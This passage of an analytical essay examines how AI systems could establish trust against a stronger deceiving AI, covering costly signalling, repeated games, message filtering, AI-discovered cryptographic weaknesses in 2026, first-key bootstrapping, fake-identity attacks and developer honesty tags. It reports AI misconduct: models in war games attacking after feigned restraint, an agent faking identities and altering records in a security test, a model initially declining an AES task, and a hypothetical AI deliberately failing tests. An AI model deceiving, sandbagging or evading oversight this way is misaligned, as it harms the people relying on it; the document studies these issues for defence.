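Spence (1973) explained in *Job Market Signaling* how such a price can convey information. Suppose half of all workers are worth 1 to an employer and half are worth 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units therefore raises a worker's wage by 1, which is worthwhile for the more productive workers, who spend 0.75, but not for the less productive ones, who would have to spend 1.5. The employer can then tell the two groups apart by their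 education, even if it taught them nothing.

The signal works only because it costs the less productive workers more. It can also leave everyone worse off. Without any signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.5. With it, the more productive workers end up with 1.25 after paying for their education, and the others get 1. A and B might likewise use a lot of resources to establish trust that they would rather have had without the effort.

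Suppose B's trust is worth 10 to an honest sender but 30 to a deceiver, who can use it to take much more from B. An honest sender will pay up to 10 for a signal, and a deceiver will give up only if the same signal would cost it at least 30. The signal therefore separates them only if each unit of it costs the deceiver at least three times as much. If each unit costs an honest sender 1, the possibilities look like this:

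| Cost of each unit to the deceiver | Units needed to deter it | What trust is worth to an honest sender after paying |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 60 | −50 |

A more capable deceiver is likely to be near the bottom of the table. If B asks for a difficult computation, a long, careful argument or a detailed plan, C can probably produce it more easily than A can. The signal may then be evidence against the sender. A would never use 15 units on a signal, but if C needed only half as much, it would use 7.5 to gain 30, so B should suspect anyone who sends a signal that large.

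Something similar has happened in the market for freelance programmers, where AI has made careful writing easy. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied job applications on Freelancer.com. Before language models were common, tailoring an application to the job took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job. An application that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Once language models were common, employers were willing to pay much less for tailored applications, which no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job. In a simulation of the market without this signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

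*Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improve weaker applicants' cover letters the most, which also makes the letters less informative. In both cases AI mainly helped weaker applicants catch up, whereas C would start with an advantage.

B should therefore look for signals that make the sender lose more if it plans to cheat. For example, A could deposit 30 units of computing power with B and get them back when the project is finished. An honest A would lose only the use of them for a while, whereas C would lose all 30 if it planned to betray B. This gives the right ratio of losses even if C is good at everything. But the sender has to trust B to return the deposit, B has to check that the computers are real and contain no trap, and C must be unable to seize them back afterwards. C might also have so many computers that losing 30 units would hardly matter to it.

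### Reputation

Spence meant his theory for people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation. If B and its partner expect to meet many times, the partner's interest in future dealings can replace a deposit.

Suppose B and its partner face the same choice in every round. The partner gets 10 if both cooperate, 15 if it betrays a cooperating B, and 4 if neither cooperates. B cooperates until its partner betrays it, then never cooperates again. Let *w* be the weight the partner gives each round relative to the one before. If the partner betrays B, it gains 5 in that round but loses 6 in every later one. Weighted this way, the later losses add up to 6*w*/(1 − *w*), which is at least 5 only if *w* is at least 5/11, or about 0.45.

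The weight depends on the partner's patience and the chance of a next round in which B can punish it. Suppose C is perfectly patient but thinks it has a 60% chance of overpowering B before they meet again. Then *w* is 0.4, which is too low for the threat of losing B's cooperation to deter C.

Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument about deals between humans and a young AI that will become a superintelligence. They compare the AI to European powers that broke treaties with Native Americans once the tribes could no longer resist. From their own point of view, the Europeans were playing the last round. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a weak AI may promise sincerely but be unable to bind the much more capable AI it becomes. This is a problem for B even if C isn't involved, because an honest A may also be growing more capable.

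But C may not be certain that it is in the last round. If it suspects that other powerful AIs are watching, or that it is in a simulation, it may still have some reason to behave well.

Language models already take the length of a game into account. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered models in tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. With the payoffs they used, the threat of permanent retaliation deters a patient player only if the chance of another round is at least one half. The models often mentioned the likely length of the match when explaining their moves, and they played differently when it changed. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models cooperated more readily, which hurt them badly against hostile opponents.

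Payne (2026) gives a more alarming example in *AI Arms and Influence*, where three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn they announced an intention and then secretly chose an action. Claude Sonnet 4 matched its announcements 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but once the crisis became nuclear, it usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but it won 75% of the games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, and its opponent cited GPT-5.2's record of not following through on threats as a reason to expect no nuclear attack. GPT-5.2 then launched a large nuclear attack, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out war.

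There were only 21 games, and those with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But the record the opponent relied on was accurate. It came from rounds in which GPT-5.2 had less reason to attack.

B can limit this danger by dividing the project into stages. With ten equal stages, B gains 1 in each honest stage and loses 2 in a dishonest one. If the partner betrays B at the first stage, B loses 2, stands aside for the other nine, and ends up with 1.6. If the partner waits until the last stage, B ends up with 7, more than the 4 it would get by never joining. But this works only if the project divides evenly. Disarmament may not, since giving up the last few weapons can matter more than giving up all the others.

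### Refusing to listen

B could also leave most messages unread. Paul Christiano and Wei Dai debated this policy online while discussing how people might protect themselves from manipulation by AI. Christiano expected to ignore messages from strangers, and said an attacker usually can't force a message in front of him. People who wanted his attention might have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability, so that an attacker would lose something even if the attack failed. Automated systems would read most messages before he did and warn him of their intended effects. He didn't expect anyone to achieve absolute trust, and he didn't think it was necessary.

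Dai was more worried about messages from friends. He asked Christiano to imagine that Dai had told an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in Dai's name, for a very long time if necessary, until Christiano adopted some ideology and began to spread it. The messages would all come from someone Christiano knew and would look like a normal conversation about right and wrong.

Dai suggested that a filter might predict what he would naturally say and flag anything else as a sign that an attacker had manipulated him. Because such a filter could also flag a real change of mind, his own assistant might advise him not to mention a new opinion, in case Christiano's filter blocked him. If the filters were bad, people might also be unable to improve them together, because any proposed improvement could be part of an attack.

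Christiano replied that he would judge a message by its likely effect on the reader instead of trying to work out whether someone had compromised the sender. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing one. That is plausible if the defender is as capable as the attacker, as he assumed, but B's filter may be much less capable than C.

Ignoring strangers protects B well against identities that C has invented, but it doesn't protect B if C has captured A. It also gives C a stronger reason to capture one of the few AIs that B still listens to.

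Refusing to listen also has disadvantages. Suppose that half the senders who invite B to join a project are sincere and that *d* is 0.1. If B ignores them all, it always gets 4. If it accepts every invitation, it gets 10 when the sender is sincere. When the sender is a deceiver, B loses 20 one time in ten and gets 4 otherwise, for an average of 1.6. Its overall average is then 5.8, which is 1.8 more per invitation than it gets by refusing to listen. By ignoring messages, B would also miss warnings about C, corrections of its own mistakes and chances to get to know new partners.

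An ideal reasoner would never expect to be worse off for reading a message that takes no resources to read, since it could always disregard it. B has reason to leave a message unread only if reading it takes up resources B needs or might damage B's judgement. B could reduce the risk to its judgement and still accept messages from strangers by restricting what they may send. A proof that a simple program can check, or a single yes or no, gives C far less room to manipulate B than a long conversation does.

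## Will encryption hold against a more capable mind?

If A and B share secret random numbers, C cannot forge a message tag, however much mathematics it knows. Digital signatures are weaker because they protect B only while C cannot solve certain mathematical problems. For decades, the main reason to think these problems were hard was that human experts had failed to solve them. In 2026, AI systems began to find weaknesses that the experts had missed, which gives B some evidence of how cryptography might fare against something like C.

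### What AI systems weakened in 2026

In July, Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, found a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was competing to become a standard of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000, with occasional human guidance.

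*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the attack recovered working keys for the smallest version of HAWK in a few hours on a single server. For HAWK-512, the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion. For HAWK-1024, it fell from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸². Attacks on these larger versions are still impractical, but restoring the intended margin of safety would have required roughly doubling the key size, and HAWK would have lost much of its appeal. Its developer soon withdrew it, according to a news summary on fast-feed.

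The model made less progress against AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer. The new attack works on seven rounds but not the full ten. It runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best seven-round attack, from 2013, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. A variant that balances data against running time improves on the 2013 attack only about sixfold.

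Designs that fewer people had studied did worse. LEA is an international standard for encryption on small devices. Breaking 13 of its 24 rounds had required about 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, but the model's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and under an hour on a desktop computer. Two Claude models found a way to recover the key of SpoC, a complete encryption design that never became a standard. Another found an error in the published security proof of the KINDI scheme and produced a working attack on the scheme.

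In September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number from a public challenge. RSA is a widely used scheme for signatures and encryption, and it fails if an attacker can factor a large number in the public key. RSA keys today usually have at least 2,048 bits. By the standard formula for the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring RSA-896, so the new record does not directly threaten keys of that size.

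Some questions about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions, seem hard even for quantum computers. NIST based two of the "post-quantum" standards it published in 2024 on these questions. ML-KEM lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Both use "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes the schemes more efficient but might also help an attacker.

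On November 30, Anthropic published four papers with results from an unreleased Claude model. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind both standards faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, called the amount of computation needed to use it on today's standards "galactic". The group's minimum is a 302-digit number of quantum operations, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The other three papers increased Anthropic's confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

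The structured-lattice result still matters to B because it weakens the usual remedy of using longer keys. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports the review group's conclusion that if designers scaled the standards up in a certain way, security against quantum computers would grow much more slowly than experts had believed. To illustrate how large such a difference can be, suppose breaking a scheme of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. Going from size 128 to 256 then multiplies the work by 2¹²⁸. If breaking it instead takes 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)² steps, the same change multiplies the work by only 2¹⁵, or about 33,000. The real attack follows a different formula, and at ordinary sizes it takes so many steps that older attacks are much faster.

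On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing discoveries by AI companies. A US official said the warning concerned a different discovery from the one about lattices, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other agencies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

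Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name the affected schemes, but they recommend moving to the new standards. This suggests, but does not confirm, that the weaknesses are in RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which those standards replace.

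It is also unclear how close anyone is to a working attack. A Turkish summary of an Axios story, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, reports that AI companies told the government they could not yet break current encryption but might be close with enough computing power.

### Which results would help a forger?

B mainly cares about forgery, and some of these results would help only an eavesdropper.

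| Target | What a full break would allow | What the 2026 result achieved |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Forged signatures | Broke the smallest version and weakened the others; nobody had deployed it |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Reading messages | A faster but still impractical attack on a weakened version |
| RSA-896 | Forged signatures and reading messages | Broke one number much smaller than those in normal use |
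| ML-KEM | Reading messages | A theoretical quantum attack, slower than older ones at real sizes |
| ML-DSA | Forged signatures | The same |
| The schemes in the December statement | Not public | Not public |

Breaking the full AES could also help a forger, because many practical systems use a cipher to generate the secret numbers for their message tags.

Eavesdroppers can also collect encrypted data now and read it once they are able to. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already doing this. A forger, by contrast, has to break the signature scheme before B acts on the message. If B checks A's signature on Monday and C breaks the scheme on Tuesday, Monday's message is still genuine. But A's signed promise is then weaker evidence to others, since A can say that C forged it. To rebut that claim, B would need proof that it received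 the promise before C broke the scheme.

Some signatures have to stay secure for decades, such as those a machine checks before accepting basic software. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* notes that owners may be unable to update these mechanisms after buying the equipment. If B's hardware has a mechanism that can't be updated, C has the hardware's whole lifetime to find a way past it.

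### What B could rely on

Judged only by the mathematics behind them, B's options rank roughly as follows, from safest to least safe:

1. **Message tags with truly random secret numbers.** Their security is a theorem, so nothing C discovers can weaken them.
2. **Hash-based signatures**, such as SLH-DSA, another NIST standard from 2024. They need only a hash function that resists attack.
3. **Lattice signatures**, such as ML-DSA. They also need certain lattice problems to be hard.
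4. **RSA and elliptic curves.** A large enough quantum computer could break both with an algorithm that has been public since 1994.

Hash-based signatures are a safer choice than lattice signatures because they give C less structure to exploit. Rompel's theorem also offers some support for this choice, because if C could reverse every one-way function, lattice signatures would fail too. C might still break the hash function A uses. Claude has already improved on known attacks against SHA-1, an old hash function, though by less than a factor of ten.

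The main drawback of SLH-DSA is that its signatures are large, at about 8 to 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature. This is a nuisance for a website handling millions of connections, but it hardly matters for a single message such as an offer to disarm.

Experts are less sure how to rank different kinds of lattice. Christopher Peikert of the University of Michigan said unstructured designs looked more secure after the November papers, according to Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns*. But in August, Daniel Simon, a cryptographer at Amazon Web Services, had claimed a fast quantum algorithm that would have threatened unstructured lattices most directly. Three researchers showed within ten days that the algorithm could not work, as *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm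 for Lattice Problems* (2026) explains. If Simon had been right, people who chose unstructured lattices out of caution would have been among the most exposed.

The gap between lattices and RSA is clearer, at least if C has a quantum computer. The review group advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards because breaking the older systems takes far fewer quantum resources than carrying out the November attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper from November 23 that used AI to make the quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient.

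Faulty software is a separate risk from weak mathematics, and the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein points out on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that it causes many security failures. Before it attacked HAWK, Claude Mythos Preview had found such faults in several major cryptographic libraries. Programs for post-quantum schemes have been in use for less time than those for RSA, so B might be less protected with a post-quantum scheme even if its mathematics is stronger.

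### Signing twice

A hybrid combines two or more schemes so that B doesn't have to rely on just one. With two signature schemes, A signs each message with both, and B accepts it only if both signatures are valid, so C has to forge both. Bernstein discusses this in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026) as a way to limit the damage from faulty post-quantum software by adding an elliptic-curve signature. Hybrids can also protect secrecy if A and B agree on two keys by different methods and mix them so that C needs both to read their messages.

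B has to insist on both signatures. If it accepts a message with only one, perhaps so it can still talk to older systems, C can attack whichever scheme is weaker.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that C can forge ML-DSA signatures and a 2% chance that it can forge SLH-DSA ones. If these risks are independent, the chance that C can forge both is 0.2%. But C may have a general method that defeats both. If B gives that a 1% chance, the total risk rises to about 1.2%, most of which comes from the general method. Adding a third or fourth signature scheme would hardly reduce this total. If B shares secret numbers with A, it would do better to add a message tag, because C could not forge the tag even with such a method.

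The review group recommends hybrids that combine schemes based on different kinds of mathematics. Government advice varies. According to *PQC Dialogue with Government Stakeholders*, notes from a meeting around early 2025, Germany's cybersecurity agency recommended combining lattice schemes with older ones, while its British counterpart saw hybrids as a step towards using post-quantum schemes alone.

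The group also wants designers to make schemes easy to replace. Replacing one can take a long time. The most important US federal systems have until the end of 2030 to adopt post-quantum methods of agreeing on keys and until the end of 2031 for signatures, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027.

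### Does surviving an attack make a scheme trustworthy?

Experts disagree about whether these discoveries should make people trust cryptography more or less. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that people should encourage attempts to break cryptography with the best AI models, because nothing else would make us trust it more. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin was more worried and described "a period of enormous volatility for cryptography".

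There is evidence for both readings. In support of Vaikuntanathan's, the attacks did the least damage to the designs experts had studied most. The model produced a billion tokens (pieces of text) before it found its attack on AES, and the attack gained little even against a weakened version. The worst failures were in designs that had received less attention. A public competition also exposed HAWK's weakness before anyone depended on it. The same happened with SIKE, another candidate, which researchers broke in 2022.

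But HAWK had passed two rounds of review by people trying to break it. And the December weaknesses are in cryptography that already protects the internet. If they are in RSA or elliptic curves, researchers had missed them for decades. Anthropic's researchers also point out that a year earlier, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers.

How much a failed attack should reassure B depends on the attacker's ability. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that a scheme has a serious flaw, and that the best human and AI researchers would find such a flaw nine times out of ten. If they look and find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if only a mind like C's could recognise the flaw, the researchers would find nothing whether or not it existed, so the chance would remain 20%.

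These tests therefore give B good reason to trust encryption against opponents no stronger than the testers, but much less reason to trust it against C. The tests also don't show that C can break all encryption. If a problem has no shortcut, C will not find one, however capable it is.

### What a stronger AI might be keeping secret

B cannot learn what C has discovered by looking at what other people have published. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and the public in late July. It shared the lattice results with several cryptographers on November 16 and published them two weeks later. For the December weaknesses, the companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. In each case, some people knew more about a scheme's weaknesses than most of those who might rely on it. The companies kept quiet to protect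 the public, but C might do so to use what it had found.

Public information about how to break encryption may also become scarcer. Cloudflare quotes Aaronson's 2025 warning that researchers will at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what a quantum computer needs to break real systems. Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the agency has asked both companies to limit this research to small teams that work closely with it. The companies appear to be continuing their tests, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

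B could search for weaknesses itself, but finding none would be weak evidence that none exist. When Anthropic first asked Claude to attack AES, the model replied that there was "nothing easy to find" and would not engage with the problem. It found the new attack only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something original. B could also give up before using its full ability, and C may have abilities that B lacks.

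B may not learn much from C's behaviour either. During the Second World War, Britain read German messages for years and hid this, sometimes by sending aircraft to "discover" ships whose positions it already knew. If C can forge A's signature, it may save the forgery for a message that matters, such as an offer to disarm. B could then infer very little from the absence of earlier forgeries.

It is much easier for C to show that it can break a scheme than to show that it cannot. B could make up a large number and ask C to factor it, and a correct answer would prove that C can. C could even support its claim without revealing its method. sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) describes how, in March 2026, Google published an estimate of what a quantum attack would require, with a zero-knowledge proof that let others verify the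 estimate without seeing the details of the attack. But if C fails to factor B's number, B cannot tell whether C was unable to do it or was pretending.

C could also spread a false rumour that a sound scheme has been broken, so that B switches to one that C can break. In late November, an Anthropic researcher's unexplained link to the review group's website was enough to start rumours that someone had broken modern encryption. B should therefore ask for a demonstration of the break before it abandons a scheme, but it may not get one in time. Anthropic found the AES attack in a week, but two of its researchers then spent nearly a month confirming it. In the meantime, B can protect itself against a false alarm by adding the new signature and still requiring the old one.

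### What a proof could settle

B could learn from a mathematical proof what C cannot have found. The most famous relevant question is whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Finding the private key that matches a public one is such a problem, because it is easy to check whether the two keys match.

If P equals NP and C has a practical method for solving NP problems, C can forge any digital signature, including hash-based ones, and B has to rely on message tags made with shared secret numbers. But a proof that P equals NP might not provide a practical method. A problem is in P if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. If that power were 100, a problem of size 256 could take 256¹⁰⁰, or 2⁸⁰⁰, steps, far more than it would take to try every 256-bit key.

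A proof that P does not equal NP would not be enough to assure B that digital signatures are secure. It would show that some problems with easily checked solutions have hard cases, but a signature scheme needs hard cases that A can produce at random, together with their solutions. In 1995, the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world in which P does not equal NP but one-way functions do not exist, so all digital signatures would be insecure.

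A proof that one-way functions exist would rule this out and, by Rompel's theorem, show that secure signatures are possible. It would also give B a specific one-way function, because Leonid Levin has constructed a function that is one-way if any function is. But Levin's function is far too inefficient to use, and the proof might not show that ML-DSA or SLH-DSA is secure. For that, B would need a proof that the particular scheme is secure at the key length A uses, including against quantum computers.

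Neither question appears to be settled, even after a year in which AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis and found many weaknesses in cryptography. C might settle one of them first. If C proved a scheme secure, it could send B the proof, which B could check without trusting C. If C instead found a fast way to break the scheme, it would have a good reason to keep it secret.

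## Where can the first trusted key come from?

To check A's signature, B needs A's public key. If B learns the key from a message, C may have written the message.

### Interception at first contact

Suppose A and B have never communicated, and C controls the only channel between them.

1. A sends B its public key. C keeps it and sends B one of its own public keys instead, under A's name.
2. B sends A its public key, and C replaces that one in the same way.
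3. A signs the message "I will not disarm" and sends it. C discards it, writes "I will disarm if you do", and signs that with its own private key.
4. B checks the signature against the key it has for A, and the check succeeds.

C can do this without breaking any cipher, and so could a much weaker being. For most of the conversation, C can pass on what A and B write and replace only the signatures, so each finds that the other answers sensibly. If B asks a question that only A could answer, C forwards it to A and returns the answer. But C has to keep intercepting their messages, because if one of A's messages reached B directly, its signature would not match the key B has on file.

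Boyd (1993), in *Security Architectures Using Formal Methods*, proved that A and B cannot create their first secure channel through cryptography alone, including by exchanging keys. In Boyd's model, an authentication channel from A is one that only A can write to, and a confidentiality channel to A is one that only A can read. If A has either kind at some moment, it must have had at least one of them at every earlier moment.

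The proof traces how each key is delivered. A's public key has to reach B over a channel that C can't write to, and a secret key has to reach A over a channel that C can't read. If a third party passes the key on, that party must already have a secure channel with A. So every new secure channel depends on an earlier one, and Boyd assumes that physical measures, such as a trusted courier, provide the first.

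The starting channel doesn't have to be authenticated. Suppose B drops a secret random number into a locked mailbox that only A can open. B can later recognise A's messages, because only A can tag them with that number, although A can't tell who left the number.

Maurer and Schmid also say, in *A Calculus for Secure Channel Establishment in Open Networks*, that cryptography cannot "create" security and can only transfer it from secure channels that exist at the start to insecure ones used later. They state this as an axiom because they thought it impossible to prove, whereas Boyd's proof relies on the model's rules for when a key transfer is secure. They show that public-key cryptography lets A and B start from a channel that C can read, as long as C can't alter what they send.

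### Asking everyone else

Without a starting channel, B might ask many other AIs which key is A's and accept the majority's answer. C can defeat this by inventing voters. Douceur showed that testing voters' computing power would only limit C to as many voters as its resources can support.

Suppose there are 100 honest AIs, of which 90 have one unit of computing power and ten have ten units. C has 150 units. If B sets a test that takes one unit, all 100 honest AIs pass and vote for A's real key, but C passes 150 times and wins with 60% of the votes. Making the test ten times harder doesn't help. C gets only 15 votes, but only ten honest AIs can pass, so C again wins with 60%.

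The honest AIs could win if each cast as many votes as its resources allowed, since together they have 190 units of computing power to C's 150. This works only while C has less computing power than all of them combined, and they would have to use most of theirs for voting.

The tests also have to be simultaneous, or C could reuse the same computers for one identity after another. B can't save effort by letting accepted voters vouch for new ones, because if five recommendations are enough, C needs only five accepted identities to bring in any number of others.

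AI systems have already tried something similar on people. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute described an agent that had created several fake identities in a failed attempt to get human reviewers to approve malicious code for a public software project. *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that when someone challenged the agent, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity. The institute had lowered the model's safeguards and given it internet access, and it acknowledged that its test design had partly enabled the behaviour, according to SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*.

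Identities are much easier to create where nobody tests for resources. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had about 1.5 million agent accounts in early 2026 but only 17,000 people behind them, or about 88 agents per person, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports that it found the site's database open to anyone, including the tokens that agents used to prove who they were. An attacker could have used these tokens to post as any of the agents, though the reports don't establish that anyone did.

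### Tests of ability

Moltbook also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script. Other sites have a similar problem. At one online marketplace, bots testing stolen passwords hid 414,210 visits by posing as AI agents, according to *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026).

*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test to tell AI agents from humans and scripts. It reverses the CAPTCHA, which asks website visitors to prove that they are human. The tester sends a dense technical story with a question about it, and the agent has 15 seconds to reply. Two more rounds follow, each depending on the earlier ones. Scripts fail because they can't understand the story, and humans fail because they can't read it in time. In a small trial, an agent running on Claude took about seven seconds per round, though it sometimes gave a wrong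 answer. Xu and colleagues calculated from typical reading and typing speeds that a human would need at least 148 seconds, but they did not test any humans.

Two agents could give each other this test when they first meet, without any central authority. It would assure B that it is dealing with a capable AI but would not identify which one, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that it would. They acknowledge that the test cannot exclude an attacker with all the abilities it measures.

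The same is true of any test of ability. If A can pass, so can any C that can do everything A can, at least as fast. Using a task that A would fail doesn't help B, because C can fail on purpose. If C sits between A and B, it can also forward B's questions to A instead of answering them itself. Such tests keep out only impostors weaker than A. To tell A from C, B has to rely on something C does not have, such as a secret, a location or a shared history.

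### What B could start from

B has several possible starting points, and each depends on someone:

| Starting point | What B gets from it | Who could corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Keys from before C existed | A key that C had no chance to replace at first contact | Anyone who has since copied A's secret or altered B's records |
| A physical meeting | The key of the machine that B met | Whoever built, moved or controls that machine |
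| Several separate channels | Copies of the key to compare | Anyone who controls all the channels, or the point where they reach B |
| A registry | The key filed under A's identifier | Whoever runs the registry or vouches for its entries |
| A key in B's training data | A key that later attackers can't easily change | B's developer, or anyone who can plant enough text in the data |

None of these helps if C has simulated B's entire world, since C would then have supplied the meeting, the registry and the memory of the old key.

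Old keys are probably the strongest option, because C cannot go back and intercept the first exchange. But they cover only AIs that existed when the keys were exchanged. If A is newer, B needs an introduction from an older AI, D, that both have dealt with. Maurer and Schmid point out that B then has to trust D to have checked A's key and to report it honestly, though A doesn't have to trust D. Longer chains of introductions are weaker. If three introducers are each 95% reliable and fail independently, the chance that none fails is about 86%.

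A meeting works best if B already knows something physical about A. For instance, if B knows that A controls a particular data centre, it can send a device there to collect the key. This shows only that the key comes from whoever controls the data centre now, which could be C. Keys that manufacturers build into chips are a substitute for a meeting, with the manufacturer taking the place of the device B would send.

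Separate channels are useful even if C controls most of them. Suppose B receives A's key by radio, by cable and from a courier, and C sends the same false key over the first two. The courier's copy will differ, so B will know that something is wrong. But it won't know which key is right, and a majority vote would pick the false one. C can also stop A and B from cooperating by corrupting just one channel and letting B discover the mismatch.

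Registries can serve far more AIs. In *AgentDID*, the party responsible for an agent creates an identifier and publishes it with the agent's public key on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain together. Organisations called issuers check claims about the agent, such as which model it runs on, and sign credentials. To authenticate A, B sends it a fresh random number, which A signs together with its credentials. B looks up A's public key, checks the signature and confirms that the credentials come from issuers on its own trusted list.

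The design has no central identity provider, but it still needs trusted starting points. Its security proof assumes that the responsible party and the issuers do their jobs honestly and that looking up an identifier returns the right key. B also has to get its list of trusted issuers from somewhere. Issuers may confirm who is responsible for an agent by checking who owns a website, in which case they rely on the organisations that assign web addresses. Douceur warned in 2002 that many systems implicitly depend on such authorities, and that a change made for unrelated reasons can then undermine their security.

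Even if everyone trusts the registry, it also has to verify who its users are before it can introduce them to each other. Boyd gives the example of a key centre whose public key every user knows. Two users, A and B, each send the centre a secret number, encrypted so that only the centre can read it, and the centre uses these numbers to send them a shared key. The scheme fails because the centre can't tell who sent which number, so an attacker, C, could send one in A's name and receive the key meant for A.

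If B is a language model, its developer could include A's public key in the training data. Someone who later intercepts B's messages can't change what B has already learned. But B also has to check signatures with that key. Lukas Finnveden, who considers this idea in Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, knows of no way for a language model to do this in a single pass through its network. B would probably need an outside program, and would then have to trust whoever runs it.

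### When the stronger party is the developer

A language model's first trusted key would usually come from its developer. The developer selects nearly everything the model has seen, including its training data, can alter the model itself, and can repeat the same conversation thousands of times with small changes. Developers also routinely lie to their models when they test them in invented situations. If a developer sincerely offered to pay a model for revealing that its goals differ from the intended ones, the model could reasonably suspect another test.

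Finnveden proposed that companies adopt a policy on when they will be honest with their models, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) gives a detailed version. The company would choose a pair of markers, called honesty tags, and promise never to intentionally deceive a model with a statement placed between them. There are two exceptions. A model's initial training data may contain false statements between the tags, so that the model can learn from real discussions of the tags. The company may also test some models with false tagged statements if it can't filter the tags out of their inputs, but it must first train those models not to trust the tags.

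Only a few designated employees could use the tags. The company would filter the tags out of everything users send, log each use and publish a compliance report every quarter. It would also encourage employees to report violations. Some versions of a model might not know about the policy, for example because the company had trained them to believe they were human. The company would promise not to make deceptive offers of cooperation to those versions, with or without tags, though it would keep a similar exception for testing. It would also intend to compensate models for harm they suffered by helping it, but the draft contains no firm commitment to do so.

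Training would teach the model to recognise tagged statements by distinguishing real tags from close imitations, such as ones with different spacing or capital letters. The company could also represent each tag by a special unit of text and block that unit in users' messages. To help the model judge whether the policy is real, the training data would include public discussion of it and, where practical, internal records of how the company applied it. The company would promise not to remove evidence of violations.

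These measures would protect a model fairly well against outsiders who pose as its developer. They can't stop the developer from lying between the tags, and the model can't inspect the logs or interview the employees. Forethought accepts that a company could fake the public discussion too, but hopes that advanced models could tell real online conversations from synthetic ones, or would think a company unlikely to go to the trouble. The first hope is reasonable if the model can detect forgeries better than its developer can make them, but not if the developer has a stronger AI to write them.

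Forethought also considers keeping the tag secret and publishing only a digest of it. A model that saw the tag could compute its digest and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the company had publicly committed to that exact tag. But the model would again need an outside program to compute the digest, and the company could make that program report a false match.

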